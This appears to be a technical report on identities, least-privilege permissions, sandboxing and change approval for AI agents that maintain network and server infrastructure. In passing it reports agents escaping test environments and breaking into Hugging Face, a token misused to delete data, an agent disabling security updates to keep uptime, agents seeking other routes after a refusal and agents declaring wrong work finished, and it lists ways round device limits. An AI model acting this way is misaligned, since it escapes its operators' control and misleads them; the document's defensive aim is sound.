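Short-lived credentials are renewed automatically, but the keys behind them, including the issuer's own, must still be replaced on a schedule. Help Net Security suggests that temporary agents expire automatically and that the owners of long-lived agents regularly justify the agents' access. When the example site retires its agent, it has to remove the directory entry, the right to request certificates and any local account left on the 48 switches. It should never give the name `agt-maint-01` to another agent, because old log lines would then be ambiguous.

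### Carrying the task number to the device

A principal identifies the agent but not the job. If the web-07 job has ticket number CHG-4821, an engineer should ideally be able to find that number in the device's own records and use it to link them to the approval and the tool call. How far the number is passed along depends on the route the agent's commands take to the device.

| Route | Where the number travels | Where it can disappear |
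|---|---|---|
| Server shell | Key ID of the SSH certificate | The server logs it at login, not beside each later command |
| Juniper switch | Comment on the commit, the command that puts prepared changes into effect | The harness leaves the comment out |
| Command line of sw-17 | No field for it | Each command takes effect at once, so there is no commit to comment on |
| Load balancer or hypervisor API | A header, an extra labelled line in the web request | The device doesn't log the header |
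| Central controller | The controller's job record | The switches log only the controller's account |

The key ID is free text that the issuer puts into the certificate. If the issuer writes `agt-maint-01:CHG-4821`, the login record on web-07 will include that text and the certificate's serial number. Nobody can change the key ID without invalidating the issuer's signature, whereas any program with access to the device can write a commit comment or a header. For comments and headers, the harness should insert the change number itself, because a model that has to copy it from the prompt will eventually copy the wrong one.

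The harness should also open a new session for each ticket. If it keeps one SSH connection open for three jobs, the login record will show the first ticket number for all of them.

Older switches often accept only a password or a plain key, neither of which can include a ticket number. The company can put a gateway in front of them that accepts the agent's certificate, records the key ID, and then logs in to the switch as `agt-maint-01`. The switch's log still lacks the ticket number, but an engineer can find it in the gateway's log by matching the account, device and time. For changes made through a controller, the company needs a copy of the controller's job record and should check that the record includes the ticket number and the agent's name.

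### When one agent hands work to another

Many harnesses let an agent start sub-agents, which are separate instances of a model with narrower jobs. The maintenance agent might start one to patch web-07. If the sub-agent uses its parent's credentials, the server will log `agt-maint-01` for both, and nobody can tell from its records which one ran a command. A sub-agent that changes anything should therefore have its own principal, such as `agt-patch-01`.

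The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to prohibit agents from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an explicit expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. For the patching job, the harness would record:

- the principals on both sides, `agt-maint-01` and `agt-patch-01`
- the ticket, CHG-4821, and the person who approved it, M. Osei
- the exact instruction that the first agent gave the second
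- the access that came with it: a shell on web-07, and nothing on the switches
- the start and expiry times
- the result that the second agent returned

The instruction needs particular care because the first agent's model wrote it. The ticket may be for pending security patches, while the instruction is to upgrade everything. The sub-agent would then do something nobody approved, even though it followed its instruction correctly.

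OAuth tokens can carry part of this chain. After the handover, the outer "act" field names `agt-patch-01`, and a second "act" field inside it names `agt-maint-01`. Under the token exchange standard, a server decides access based on the person and the current agent, and treats earlier agents as information only. The issuer must therefore ensure that no handover expands access. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that is meant to carry such limits along a whole chain of calls.

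Chains get harder to follow when an agent acts for several people. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* observes that an agent may act for more than one principal within a single task. If the maintenance agent combines two departments' tickets into one visit to sw-17, each command still needs its ticket number. Otherwise the second department's approval could appear to cover a change that only the first requested.

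### NIST's concept paper

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In February 2026 it proposed such a project for agents in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and took comments until 2 April. The paper is a project proposal with a long list of questions, though IT Brew describes it as detailing best practices. The questions include what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that information should change with each task, and how to set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

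The proposal covers identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the people they act for, logging their actions and tracking the data that reaches them. Booth and colleagues consider MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, among other standards, and limit the first phase to agents inside an enterprise. They suggest three uses: office work, security analysis, and software development and deployment. They do not list network operations as a use or SSH as a standard, so the eventual guidance may be more useful for the example site's APIs than for sw-17's command line.

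The paper drew more than 600 responses, which helped shape *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets call for every agent to have an accountable identity traceable to whoever launched it, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a record that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. The project's name now contains "SI" ("super intelligence") instead of "AI" because a September executive order changed the term federal agencies use.

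FedScoop reports that in September the centre outlined a demonstration in a software development and deployment environment. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, is scheduled to give a talk on 10 November, and its abstract still describes the project as "planned" (*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). The centre has not yet published the practice guide, which will include example configurations from its laboratory.

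## Set permissions on each kind of device

Once each agent has its own principal, the company can decide what that principal may do. The usual standard is least privilege, which means an account has only the rights its job requires, and only while the job lasts. The web-07 job doesn't require the agent to delete a virtual machine or create a user account, so the devices should block both actions.

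Permissions limit the damage an agent's account can do, whatever the cause. If the account can't delete snapshots, the agent can't delete them by mistake, by overreaching, or by following instructions planted in text it reads, and neither can someone who steals its key. The Australian Signals Directorate calls strict adherence to least privilege critical and advises companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Editing trunk ports is hard to call low-risk, so a company that lets an agent do it has gone beyond this advice and has more reason to keep the agent's permissions tight.

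### Why written instructions are not limits

The quickest way to restrict an agent is to tell it what not to do. Coding agents, for example, read a file of standing instructions at the start of a job. The example site could add "Never change a trunk port's VLAN list without the word add" to its agent's instructions. The model would probably comply most of the time, but when it didn't, the switch would still accept the wrong command.

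Shah and Kathrotia report that 84–96% of the security rules in instruction files had no matching control in the harness. The figure comes from *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026), which examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A program picked out 4,661 lines or sentences with words such as "never" or "must", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. The model compared each rule with Claude Code's documented controls and found a match for 16.6%. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages. By their strict standard, under which a control must cover the whole rule, only 4.4% had a match.

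Claude Code can enforce the instruction "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. Its built-in controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they can match a command or a file path but can't inspect a file's content for secrets. The person who writes an instruction gets no indication of whether these controls can enforce it.

Yan's study is good evidence that a written rule often has no control behind it, but the exact percentage probably won't carry over to an operations agent. Most of the files came from recent, little-known projects, and none was chosen because it governed network equipment. In a second collection, the language model found matches for 25.1% of the rules. Yan measured whether Claude Code offers a matching control, not whether the developers had switched it on or enforced the rule another way, such as with their own script.

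Instructions are still worth writing, because good ones reduce the number of out-of-scope actions an agent attempts. Yan cites earlier work in which removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. Permissions on the device stop the remaining attempts.

### Switches and routers

Command authorization checks whether an account may run each command on a given device. Switches and routers commonly do this through TACACS+, a protocol documented in RFC 8907. When the agent enters a command on sw-17, the switch sends the account name and the command to a central server. The server checks them against its rules and returns a pass or a fail. If the command fails the check, the switch discards it and prints an error.

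The VLAN change needs only a few rules. In simplified notation, since each server product has its own syntax, they could look like this:

```
permit  ^show interfaces trunk$
permit  ^configure terminal$
permit  ^interface GigabitEthernet1/0/12$
permit  ^switchport trunk allowed vlan add 210$
permit  ^(exit|end)$
permit  ^write memory$
deny    .*
```

The characters `^` and `$` mark the start and end of a command. The server applies the first rule that matches, so the last line refuses any command that no earlier line permits.

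| Command on port 12 | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `switchport trunk allowed vlan add 210` | Runs | Matches the fourth rule |
| `switchport trunk allowed vlan 210` | Refused | Lacks "add" |
| `switchport trunk allowed vlan remove 20` | Refused | No rule permits "remove" |
| `switchport trunk allowed vlan add 2101` | Refused | The `$` after 210 rules out further digits |
| `no switchport trunk allowed vlan` | Refused | No rule permits it; it would open the port to every VLAN |

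These rules prevent the trunk mistake. Engineers should also test abbreviations such as `sw tr all vl 210`, because a pattern for the full command won't match an abbreviation unless the switch expands it before sending it to the server.

The control can check the full text of a single command, but nothing outside it. The command that adds VLAN 210 doesn't name a port, because the agent selects the port in an earlier command. Suppose one ticket calls for adding VLAN 210 to port 12, and another on the same night calls for adding VLAN 220 to port 14. The server would need to permit both ports and both VLANs, so it would also permit VLAN 210 on port 14. The server also can't check whether 210 is the right number or which VLANs the port currently allows.

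The rules above apply to only one ticket, so software has to generate them from the approved ticket and remove them afterwards. A permanent rule that permits `add` with any single VLAN on any port is much easier to maintain. It still prevents the trunk mistake on all 48 switches, but it lets the agent add the wrong VLAN or pick the wrong port. A small team might reasonably start with the permanent rule and rely on other checks to catch those two errors.

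The company also has to decide what happens when a switch can't reach the TACACS+ server. Some configurations let any logged-in user run any command in that case. This would remove the agent's limits during a network fault, when it might well be attempting a repair. It is safer to block the agent's commands and give engineers a separate emergency account.

TACACS+ rules for the command line don't normally cover NETCONF and RESTCONF, the interfaces for structured configuration data. RFC 8341 defines access control for those two, with rules that permit or refuse reading, creating, updating or deleting a particular configuration item, which can be as small as one setting on one port. This solves the problem with the two tickets, because a rule can cover port 12 without covering port 14.

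Whether RFC 8341 can prevent the trunk mistake depends on how the switch stores its VLANs. In the vendor-neutral OpenConfig model, the VLANs on a trunk port are separate entries in a list. A rule can then let the agent create entries but not delete them, so it could add VLAN 210 but not remove the other four. Other models store the whole list as one piece of text. Adding a VLAN then requires permission to update the text, which also lets the agent replace it, and RFC 8341 cannot restrict the new value.

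### How a shell or a broad token makes the rule useless

The rule about `add` protects port 12 only if every other way of changing the port is at least as restricted. Many modern switches run Linux and offer a shell, from which a user can change the configuration while bypassing command authorization. The `copy` command can load a whole file of configuration lines, and the switch may check only the `copy` command itself. The rules above block both, but a list of forbidden commands could easily miss one of them.

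The agent may also be able to act through an account other than its own. Suppose it has a general-purpose shell on ops-02, the server where its harness runs, and an engineer has left a token for the central controller in a file there. The agent could use that token to send sw-17 a new port configuration. The switch would accept the command because it would come from the controller's account, which has to be able to configure everything. The PocketOS deletion followed this pattern, with a token whose creator intended it only for managing web domains.

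The company can test for such gaps by logging in as the agent and trying to remove a VLAN from a spare port through each interface in the inventory. Every attempt should fail. The tester should also search ops-02 for any credential the agent's shell can read.

### Load balancers

Load balancers usually have a fixed set of roles, and some can confine a role to part of the configuration. F5 calls these parts partitions in BIG-IP, its widely used load balancer. BIG-IP's Operator role lets an account enable and disable pool members but not create or delete them. If the web servers have their own partition and the agent's role is confined to it, the agent can take web-07 out of the pool and put it back, but can't enable or disable the mail servers.

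However, the role covers every member in the partition, so it can't restrict the agent to web-07. It also can't block a request that would leave the pool below its minimum size. Those limits depend on the content of each request and the state of the pool, so enforcing them requires a gateway or MCP server in front of the load balancer. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Aaron Beardslee of the security firm Securonix describes a similar arrangement in which his sub-agents run under user accounts and get specific access through an MCP server.

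The operator has to write this check. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks, the ready-made software for building a harness. All three could control which tools an agent was offered, but none checked the values in each call by default. A framework could therefore withhold the tool "delete pool" but would pass on a request to disable the wrong server. The gateway, not the agent, should hold the load balancer's credential, because an agent that has it can bypass the gateway.

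### Servers

On Linux, `sudo` lets an ordinary account run chosen commands as root, the administrator account. This rule for web-07 permits two scripts and nothing else:

```
agt-maint-01 web-07 = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/patch-job "", /usr/local/sbin/reboot-job ""
```

The empty quotation marks stop the agent from passing any arguments to the script, which `sudo` would otherwise allow. This matters because many ordinary programs, including package managers, have options that start other programs. An agent that can run a package manager as root with any arguments effectively has full control of the server.

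`sudo` can match a command and its arguments, but it can't check a condition such as "only if a snapshot exists" or "only if the server is out of the pool". The scripts can check these conditions. `patch-job` would query the hypervisor for a recent snapshot before it installs anything, and `reboot-job` would query the load balancer. Each script then needs a read-only credential that the agent can't read, and the agent must not be able to edit the scripts or the list of sources from which the server downloads packages.

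A rule that permits everything except some dangerous commands is much weaker than one that permits only listed commands. The `sudo` manual warns that a user can get around such a rule by copying a forbidden program under a new name. Lists of forbidden commands in agent software have the same weakness. Yan quotes a review that found such lists 69% to 98.6% "fragile", but Yan doesn't explain how the review measured fragility.

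Mandatory access control adds limits that the operating system applies even to processes running as root. SELinux does this with labels on files and processes, and AppArmor with a list of file paths for each program. The example site could use either to stop `patch-job` from changing the audit settings or deleting security logs. Neither would restrict the patching itself much, because a package manager has to write to large parts of the disk. They also can't limit a program to sensible changes once they let it edit a file, such as a web server's configuration.

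Just Enough Administration provides finer control on Windows servers. This feature of PowerShell, Microsoft's command language for administrators, creates a restricted endpoint where a user can run only listed commands, and the list can limit the values of each parameter. It could, for example, let an agent restart the web service but no other service. The limits fail if the same account can also log in to an ordinary PowerShell session, or if a permitted command can run arbitrary code. As with `sudo`, checking a condition that depends on another system requires a custom script.

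### Hypervisors

A hypervisor role is a set of rights over chosen virtual machines. VMware's vSphere has separate rights for creating a snapshot, deleting one and reverting a machine to one, so the agent's role can include only the right to create them. Proxmox, an open-source alternative, combines creation and deletion in a single right, so a company that uses it would need a gateway to allow one without the other.

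An agent that can't delete snapshots will eventually fill the storage unless something else removes the old ones. A scheduled script under another account can do this by a fixed rule, such as deleting snapshots older than seven days. Roles generally can't limit how many snapshots an agent takes or require a minimum of free space.

Which machines the agent's role covers matters as much as which rights it grants. If the TACACS+ server, the log collector and the backup server run as virtual machines, an agent with rights over all 300 virtual machines can reach them through the hypervisor without logging in to them. It could switch off the log collector. If it has the right to restore snapshots, it could also return the collector to last week's state, erasing the records since then. These machines belong in a separate folder that the agent's role does not cover.

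### The permission table for the nightly job

All the permissions below belong to `agt-maint-01`. The last column lists what the device can't enforce and a later check has to cover.

| Task | Permitted | Refused | Enforced by | Not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take web-07 out of the pool and return it | Disable and enable web-07, if enough other servers remain | Other members, pool settings, certificates | Operator role, plus a gateway | Whether the agent remembers to return web-07 |
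| Take a snapshot | Create a snapshot of web-07 | Delete or restore snapshots, delete machines or disks, change their networks | Hypervisor role | Whether the snapshot is usable |
| Install patches | Run `patch-job` | Every other command as root | `sudo`, mandatory access control, the script's snapshot check | Whether the website works with the new software |
| Reboot | Run `reboot-job` | Reboots while web-07 is in the pool | `sudo` and the script's pool check | Whether web-07 comes back up |
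| Add VLAN 210 | Enter port 12 of sw-17, add VLAN 210, save | Every other port, VLAN and setting | TACACS+ rules for this ticket | Whether 210 is the number the requester needed |
| Check the results | Read port 12's VLANs, the pool's state and the snapshot list | The full switch configuration, stored keys, other servers' files | TACACS+ rules, read-only roles | Whether the agent reads them |
| Connect to other systems | The devices above, the ticketing system, the certificate issuer and the model provider | Every other destination | Firewall outside ops-02 | What the agent sends to a permitted destination |

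The devices should check these permissions at every command or request. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks rights only once, at start-up, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer valid. The example site would have such an outdated decision if the gateway approved the web-07 job at 00:30 and then accepted the agent's requests until morning, even after M. Osei had withdrawn the ticket.

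### Rights the agent should never have

In the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an insider gets the patching agent to delete the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access across the file system because its job is to install software. The guidance calls this pattern a "confused deputy": a user with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to do something the user can't. A token that identifies the requester helps only if the server checks it. It is simpler to prevent the agent from deleting logs for anyone. The example site's agent can't delete them because it can run only two scripts as root and has no account on the firewall.

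Deleting logs is one of several actions that would undermine the other controls, so the agent's account should be unable to change any of the following:

- **Its own rights.** An agent that can edit the `sudo` rules, hypervisor roles or TACACS+ rules has, in effect, every right those systems can grant. The same applies to the list of approved tickets, if software generates permissions from it.
- **The login servers.** If the agent can direct sw-17 to a different TACACS+ server, that server can approve every command.
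- **The log settings.** A single command can stop a switch from sending its records to the collector, and the missing records might look like a quiet night.
- **The backups.** They are the last resort when every other control has failed, so a different account should create and delete them, preferably on a system the agent can't reach.

An agent can change such settings without being malicious. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that has to maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. Shah and Kathrotia argue that active approvals and the audit log should also be kept in a store the agent can't modify, which rules out an ordinary folder on ops-02.

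### Read access and the secrets it exposes

The software that monitors the agent has to read the VLAN lists, the pool's state, the snapshots and the logs. It should have its own read-only account, such as `mon-read-01`. If it used the agent's account, suspending that account would also cut off the monitoring software's access.

Even read access can expose secrets. A switch's full configuration typically contains password hashes, the keys for other management protocols and the secret it shares with the TACACS+ server, sometimes in a form that is easy to decode. RFC 8907 describes TACACS+'s built-in protection as obfuscation rather than encryption. An attacker who has the shared secret and can intercept traffic between the switch and the server could forge the server's approval for any command. On a load balancer, the secrets may include the private keys of the company's websites, and a copy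 of a virtual machine's disk contains everything stored on it.

TACACS+ can refuse a command that displays secrets, but it can't remove secrets from the output of a command it permits. The rules for sw-17 therefore permit `show interfaces trunk`, which lists the VLANs, and refuse `show running-config`, which prints the full configuration. The access controls in RFC 8341 can hide individual items, but by default they let users read most of the configuration.

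Secrets need more protection from an agent than from ordinary monitoring software, because anything the agent reads enters its prompt and so reaches the model provider. If the monitoring system needs the full configuration, it can fetch the file under `mon-read-01`, store it in a protected place and give the agent a copy without the secrets.

### Outbound connections and controls outside the agent

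Limits on outbound connections restrict where the agent can send data and which systems it can attack. The simplest limit is a firewall that blocks all traffic from ops-02 except to a short list of addresses and ports. Beardslee told IT Brew that his agents can communicate only on "very specific ports to a very specific target". In the same article, Meghan Hollis of Gartner said companies can isolate agents with familiar tools such as network segmentation and firewall rules, without buying a dedicated product.

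The servers the agent patches need the same limits on outbound connections, because a command the agent runs on web-07 connects from web-07. That server needs access to a local copy of the package sources, not the whole internet. The local package server shouldn't have unrestricted internet access either, because an agent that took control of it could use it to get out. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a software-package server in their test environment before they broke into Hugging Face. A firewall also has to let the agent send prompts to the model provider, and it can't check whether their contents are safe to send.

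The firewall should run on a separate device, because an agent with enough rights on ops-02 could change a firewall that ran there. NVIDIA (2026) argues for isolation in general by comparison with web browsers. It says the web became safer when browsers began to isolate each page instead of relying on developers to write harmless ones. NVIDIA released its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September, after several AI laboratories had reported that agents escaped their test environments.

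The platform's main software, OpenShell, runs an agent in a sandbox and passes the agent's network traffic through a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor blocks every connection that the operator's policy does not permit. NVIDIA states that, for web APIs and MCP, the supervisor can let an agent read but not write. It also keeps the real credentials out of the sandbox and inserts them into a request only after the request passes the checks. At the example site, this would keep the load balancer's token out of the agent's reach.

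OpenShell would help much less with sw-17. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, OpenShell by default checks the destination, the port and the program that opens the connection, and the proxy then relays the data without inspecting it. The documentation describes closer inspection for web requests but not for SSH. OpenShell could therefore let the agent connect to sw-17 and no other switch, but it probably couldn't distinguish the VLAN command with "add" from the one without it, so the company would still need TACACS+.

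Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry, the platform's other part, monitors the agent from separate hardware and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a processor that handles network traffic. In one of NVIDIA's server designs, this processor is on the path between the agent and its model. Sentry requires supported hardware, so a company that runs a harness on an ordinary server and rents a model from a provider can probably use only OpenShell.

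The published evidence for the platform comes mainly from NVIDIA. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes a test in which agents spent nine hours over twelve sessions trying to get write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on their requests and wrongly approved one. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and the agents wrote nothing to the repository. The result is encouraging because a fixed check caught the reviewer's error, but the test was short, covered only one target, and was run by the vendor.

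An NVIDIA vice president also claimed that the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Mint's *Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform could stop Hugging Face-style AI hacks* (2026). The claim is plausible because the agents had to reach systems outside their test, but nobody has confirmed it by repeating the incident with the platform in place. The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026) notes that the platform contains an agent's actions but doesn't stop the model from making mistakes. For example, an agent could disable the wrong web server through a permitted interface without leaving its sandbox.

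### The cost of narrow rights

Narrow permissions also block useful work. The example site's agent can't set up a new trunk port, because that requires the VLAN command without "add". If a patch breaks web-07 at 1am, the agent can't return the server to its snapshot, though that may be the right repair. An engineer has to do both. Suppose 2% of the 120 daily changes are legitimate ones that the devices refuse. An engineer would then handle about 17 refusals a week, which would take just over four hours at 15 minutes each.

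Refusing a command can also lead an agent to attempt the same change by another route. Help Net Security reports that, according to NVIDIA, agents may stray from their task when they encounter a blocked action, a bug or a missing tool. For example, an agent that can't add a VLAN on the command line may try the controller instead. The harness should therefore end or at least pause the job after a refusal and report the refused command to an engineer. It also helps to tell the agent to stop and report refusals, provided that the other routes are closed in case it doesn't.

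The rules need updating as switches, servers and jobs change. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes a routine for OpenShell in which engineers read the denied requests, find which destination, program or type of request the policy lacks, and then add it. The routine is sensible, but it only adds permissions. Engineers under pressure will tend to permit a whole program or address range to avoid the next refusal, and after a year the agent may have most of the rights that the company withheld at first.

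To counteract this, each exception should expire after a set time unless its owner renews it, and once a quarter the company should remove every permission the agent hasn't used, except those it needs for rare jobs. OpenShell's policy prover can help with the review. It uses formal logic to check whether a proposed policy stays within limits set by the operator and, if it doesn't, identifies an action that would exceed them. It checks only the permissions it models, so a person would still need to review the `sudo` and TACACS+ rules.

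At the example site, detailed rules are probably worth the effort for actions that are hard to reverse or could cut off many machines, such as deleting snapshots and replacing VLAN lists. A separate rule for every port and ticket is harder to justify if the agent mostly makes small, reversible changes and somebody checks them promptly.

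## Check, approve and stage each change

Permissions limit what an agent can change, but they can't show whether a permitted change is correct. To check that, the company has to compare the change with the ticket and the device's current state, preferably before the device accepts it.

Suppose the new virtual machine on hv-03 must be able to move to any other host, so ticket CHG-4830 asks for VLAN 210 on the trunk ports of all 20 hosts at the example site. Each host runs 15 virtual machines. The agent drafts the commands, and separate software checks and applies them. If the agent leaves out "add" in every command and all 20 take effect at once, all 300 virtual machines lose their connection. Command authorization would block these commands at the command line, but not the same change made through a controller, so the company needs other ways to catch the error.

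| Step | Catches the trunk mistake if | Misses it if |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the current configuration | It covers the port's whole VLAN list, before and after | It covers only the new command |
| Policy check | A rule forbids losing VLANs that the ticket doesn't name | The rules cover only the format and the range of VLAN numbers |
| Trial network | The tests include the port's old VLANs | The tests include only VLAN 210 |
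| Approval | The approver reads a list of the VLANs that will disappear | The approver sees only the command, or approves out of habit |
| First port | Someone measures whether the host's virtual machines still answer | Someone measures only whether the port is up |
| Remaining ports | A failed measurement stops the rollout | The rollout continues on a schedule |

### Compare the change with the current configuration

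Because sw-17 applies each command at once, there is no draft for anyone to inspect. A program can instead read port 12's VLAN list, work out what the command would do, and print the result:

```
sw-17, port 12 (host hv-03)
  allowed VLANs now:    10, 20, 30, 40
  allowed VLANs after:  210
  removed:              10, 20, 30, 40
  added:                210
```

Juniper switches and many other devices that support NETCONF keep a candidate configuration, a draft that has no effect until someone commits it. The device itself can compare the draft with the running configuration, so the company doesn't have to write a program that imitates the switch.

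Any comparison can go out of date. If an engineer adds VLAN 50 to port 12 while the ticket waits for approval, the "now" list of VLANs is wrong. The program should read the port again just before applying the change, and cancel the change if the list is different.

### Check the result against fixed rules

A policy check compares the predicted result with the ticket. If *B* is the set of VLANs before the change, *P* the VLANs that the ticket adds and *R* the VLANs that it removes, the only acceptable result is

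(*B* ∪ *P*) ∖ *R*

that is, the old list plus the additions, minus the removals. For port 12, *B* is {10, 20, 30, 40}, *P* is {210} and *R* is empty, so the port has to end up with {10, 20, 30, 40, 210}. The trunk mistake produces {210}, and the program rejects it. Some rules can apply to every ticket, for instance that a host's port always keeps its management VLAN, VLAN 10. None of this helps if the requester typed 201 instead of 210 and VLAN 201 also exists.

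An independent check should make this comparison, even though the agent would probably get it right most of the time. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of 185 sources, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) define an agent's level of autonomy by the tools it may use to read, the tools it may use to write, and the checks it can't bypass. They argue that the model may suggest a change is safe, but an independent check has to establish it before anything reaches a device. They also argue that tickets and log text may support a hypothesis but can't justify a change by themselves. The argument for an independent check is convincing because a model that misreads the VLAN list when it writes the command may misread it again when it reviews the command.

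Bilal and colleagues also find that the evidence for agents is fairly strong for reading and diagnosis but much less complete for configuration changes. They recommend network verifiers, but caution that the verifiers' good record with changes in general doesn't show that an agent has used one successfully.

When a check rejects a draft, the harness should tell the agent why. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks that included an attack. Agents safely completed 9 of them at first, 37 when the refusal came with structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the reason to revise their plan. At the example site, the reason would be "removes VLANs 10, 20, 30 and 40; the ticket names no removals", and the agent could add the missing word. The agent can safely try again because the change is still a draft. If a device refuses a live command, the harness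 should pause the job.

### Try the change on a copy of the network

A simulator computes how a network would behave from its configuration files, without running switch software. Bilal and colleagues describe three related programs. Batfish derives the paths that traffic would take under a proposed configuration, and Minesweeper checks a wider range of properties. VeriFlow sits between a central controller and the devices and blocks unsafe forwarding rules as the controller issues them. An emulator runs the vendor's own switch software on virtual machines, so it also shows how a command behaves, including whether it replaces a list or extends it.

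Either kind of trial can miss the trunk mistake. A simulation that includes only the routers has no trunk port to break. On an emulated copy of sw-17, the faulty command does connect VLAN 210, so a test of whether machines on VLAN 210 can reach each other will pass. The tests also need to check that VLANs 10, 20, 30 and 40 still work, which is easy to forget because nobody asked to change those VLANs.

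A test of the final state can miss temporary failures during a change. If the new virtual machine moves to another host before that host's port carries VLAN 210, the machine loses its connection until the port is updated, even though the final state is correct. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) replays an emulated network in a formal model to score each of an agent's actions separately.

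An accurate copy of 48 switches takes work to build and more work to keep current. The example site could reasonably reserve trials for changes that affect many ports and rely on the comparison and the fixed rules for the rest.

### How reliably agents make changes

In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most detailed evidence on agents that configure networks through vendors' command lines. They turned exercises from manuals, tutorials and community labs into 96 templates, then generated five versions of each with different addresses and names. Each of the 480 tasks gave the agent a small emulated network and a goal in plain English. The agent had 20 turns to read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostics, wait or submit its work. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved. Four models attempted every task with and without extended reasoning, for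 3,840 runs in all.

| Model | Reasoning | Runs that passed every test | Runs that submitted a wrong configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 4.6% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 9.4% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | Off | 23.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | On | 42.1% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Off | 65.6% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | 79.4% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 85.2% | 3.3% |
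| DeepSeek V4 Pro | On | 73.8% | 9.8% |

The last column matters most to an operator because it covers runs in which the agent declared the job finished when it wasn't. Most of the remaining runs reached the turn limit, and some of those had already met the goal. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse with reasoning turned on, partly because it submitted 7.9% of its runs without trying to configure anything. In some of these runs, it requested several actions at once, received an error and gave up.

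Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds. Some agents lacked knowledge of a protocol or command, some ran diagnostics until they had no turns left for the work, and some gave up after an unexpected reply. The fourth kind is the most worrying for a company, because the agent changed something the task had specified. One agent replaced the addresses it had been given with its own consistent but wrong scheme. A policy check that compares the draft with the ticket would catch this.

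An agent could pass the hidden tests and still break something, because the tests look for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly prohibits them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but don't measure how often it happened. In their sample run, which passed every test, the agent entered a routing setting on one interface, and the router silently replaced an earlier setting there, much as sw-17 replaces a VLAN list. The agent noticed after a 30-second wait and repaired it, but until then another router had no route to a network it was supposed to reach. On a live network, this would have been a short outage.

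The pass rates don't apply directly to the example site. The tasks cover routing and tunnels, not VLANs on trunk ports, and most are harder than adding one VLAN. The study also leaves out the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It does show that a good agent can still submit wrong work, so operators shouldn't rely on the agent's own report to decide whether a change is complete.

For servers, the best-known results concern diagnosis more than routine changes. In the original *ITBench*, agents resolved only 11.4% of the scenarios in site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) reports that frontier models scored below 50% in May on a newer set of scenarios, where the agent has to find the cause of a fault in Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many servers. The results aren't directly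 comparable, and models released since then may well do better.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* examines 310 runs on the original benchmark and reports 2.6 kinds of failure per run for Gemini 3 Flash, one of the stronger models. Fixing one weakness may therefore not be enough to make a failed run succeed. AIOpsLab, a related test environment, injects faults into a group of small services and tracks the agent from detection to repair. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which agents recovered worst when a tool returned plausible but wrong data without an error code. None of these results covers a scheduled job such as patching web-07, so a company that wants a success rate for its own maintenance work will have to measure it.

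### Decide which changes need a person

If an engineer spent five minutes on each of the agent's 120 daily changes, approvals would take ten hours a day. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that avoids this by using fixed rules to block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, so a person decides only the rest. The gate sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. For network and server changes, the number of machines a mistake could affect is a practical measure of damage.

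| | Affects one port or machine | Affects many |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Add a VLAN to one port: automatic, if the checks pass | Add a VLAN to 20 ports: one approval for the whole set, then a staged rollout |
| **Hard to undo** | Delete an old snapshot: a person approves | Delete a group of virtual machines: closed to the agent |

If six changes a day need approval, the engineer's share falls to half an hour, and a careful reading becomes realistic.

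The approver needs to see what the change will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that comparisons of old and new text are the most informative, but most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of failures with agents' file operations and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 of the 105, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action, for example because it named a script without describing what the script would do.

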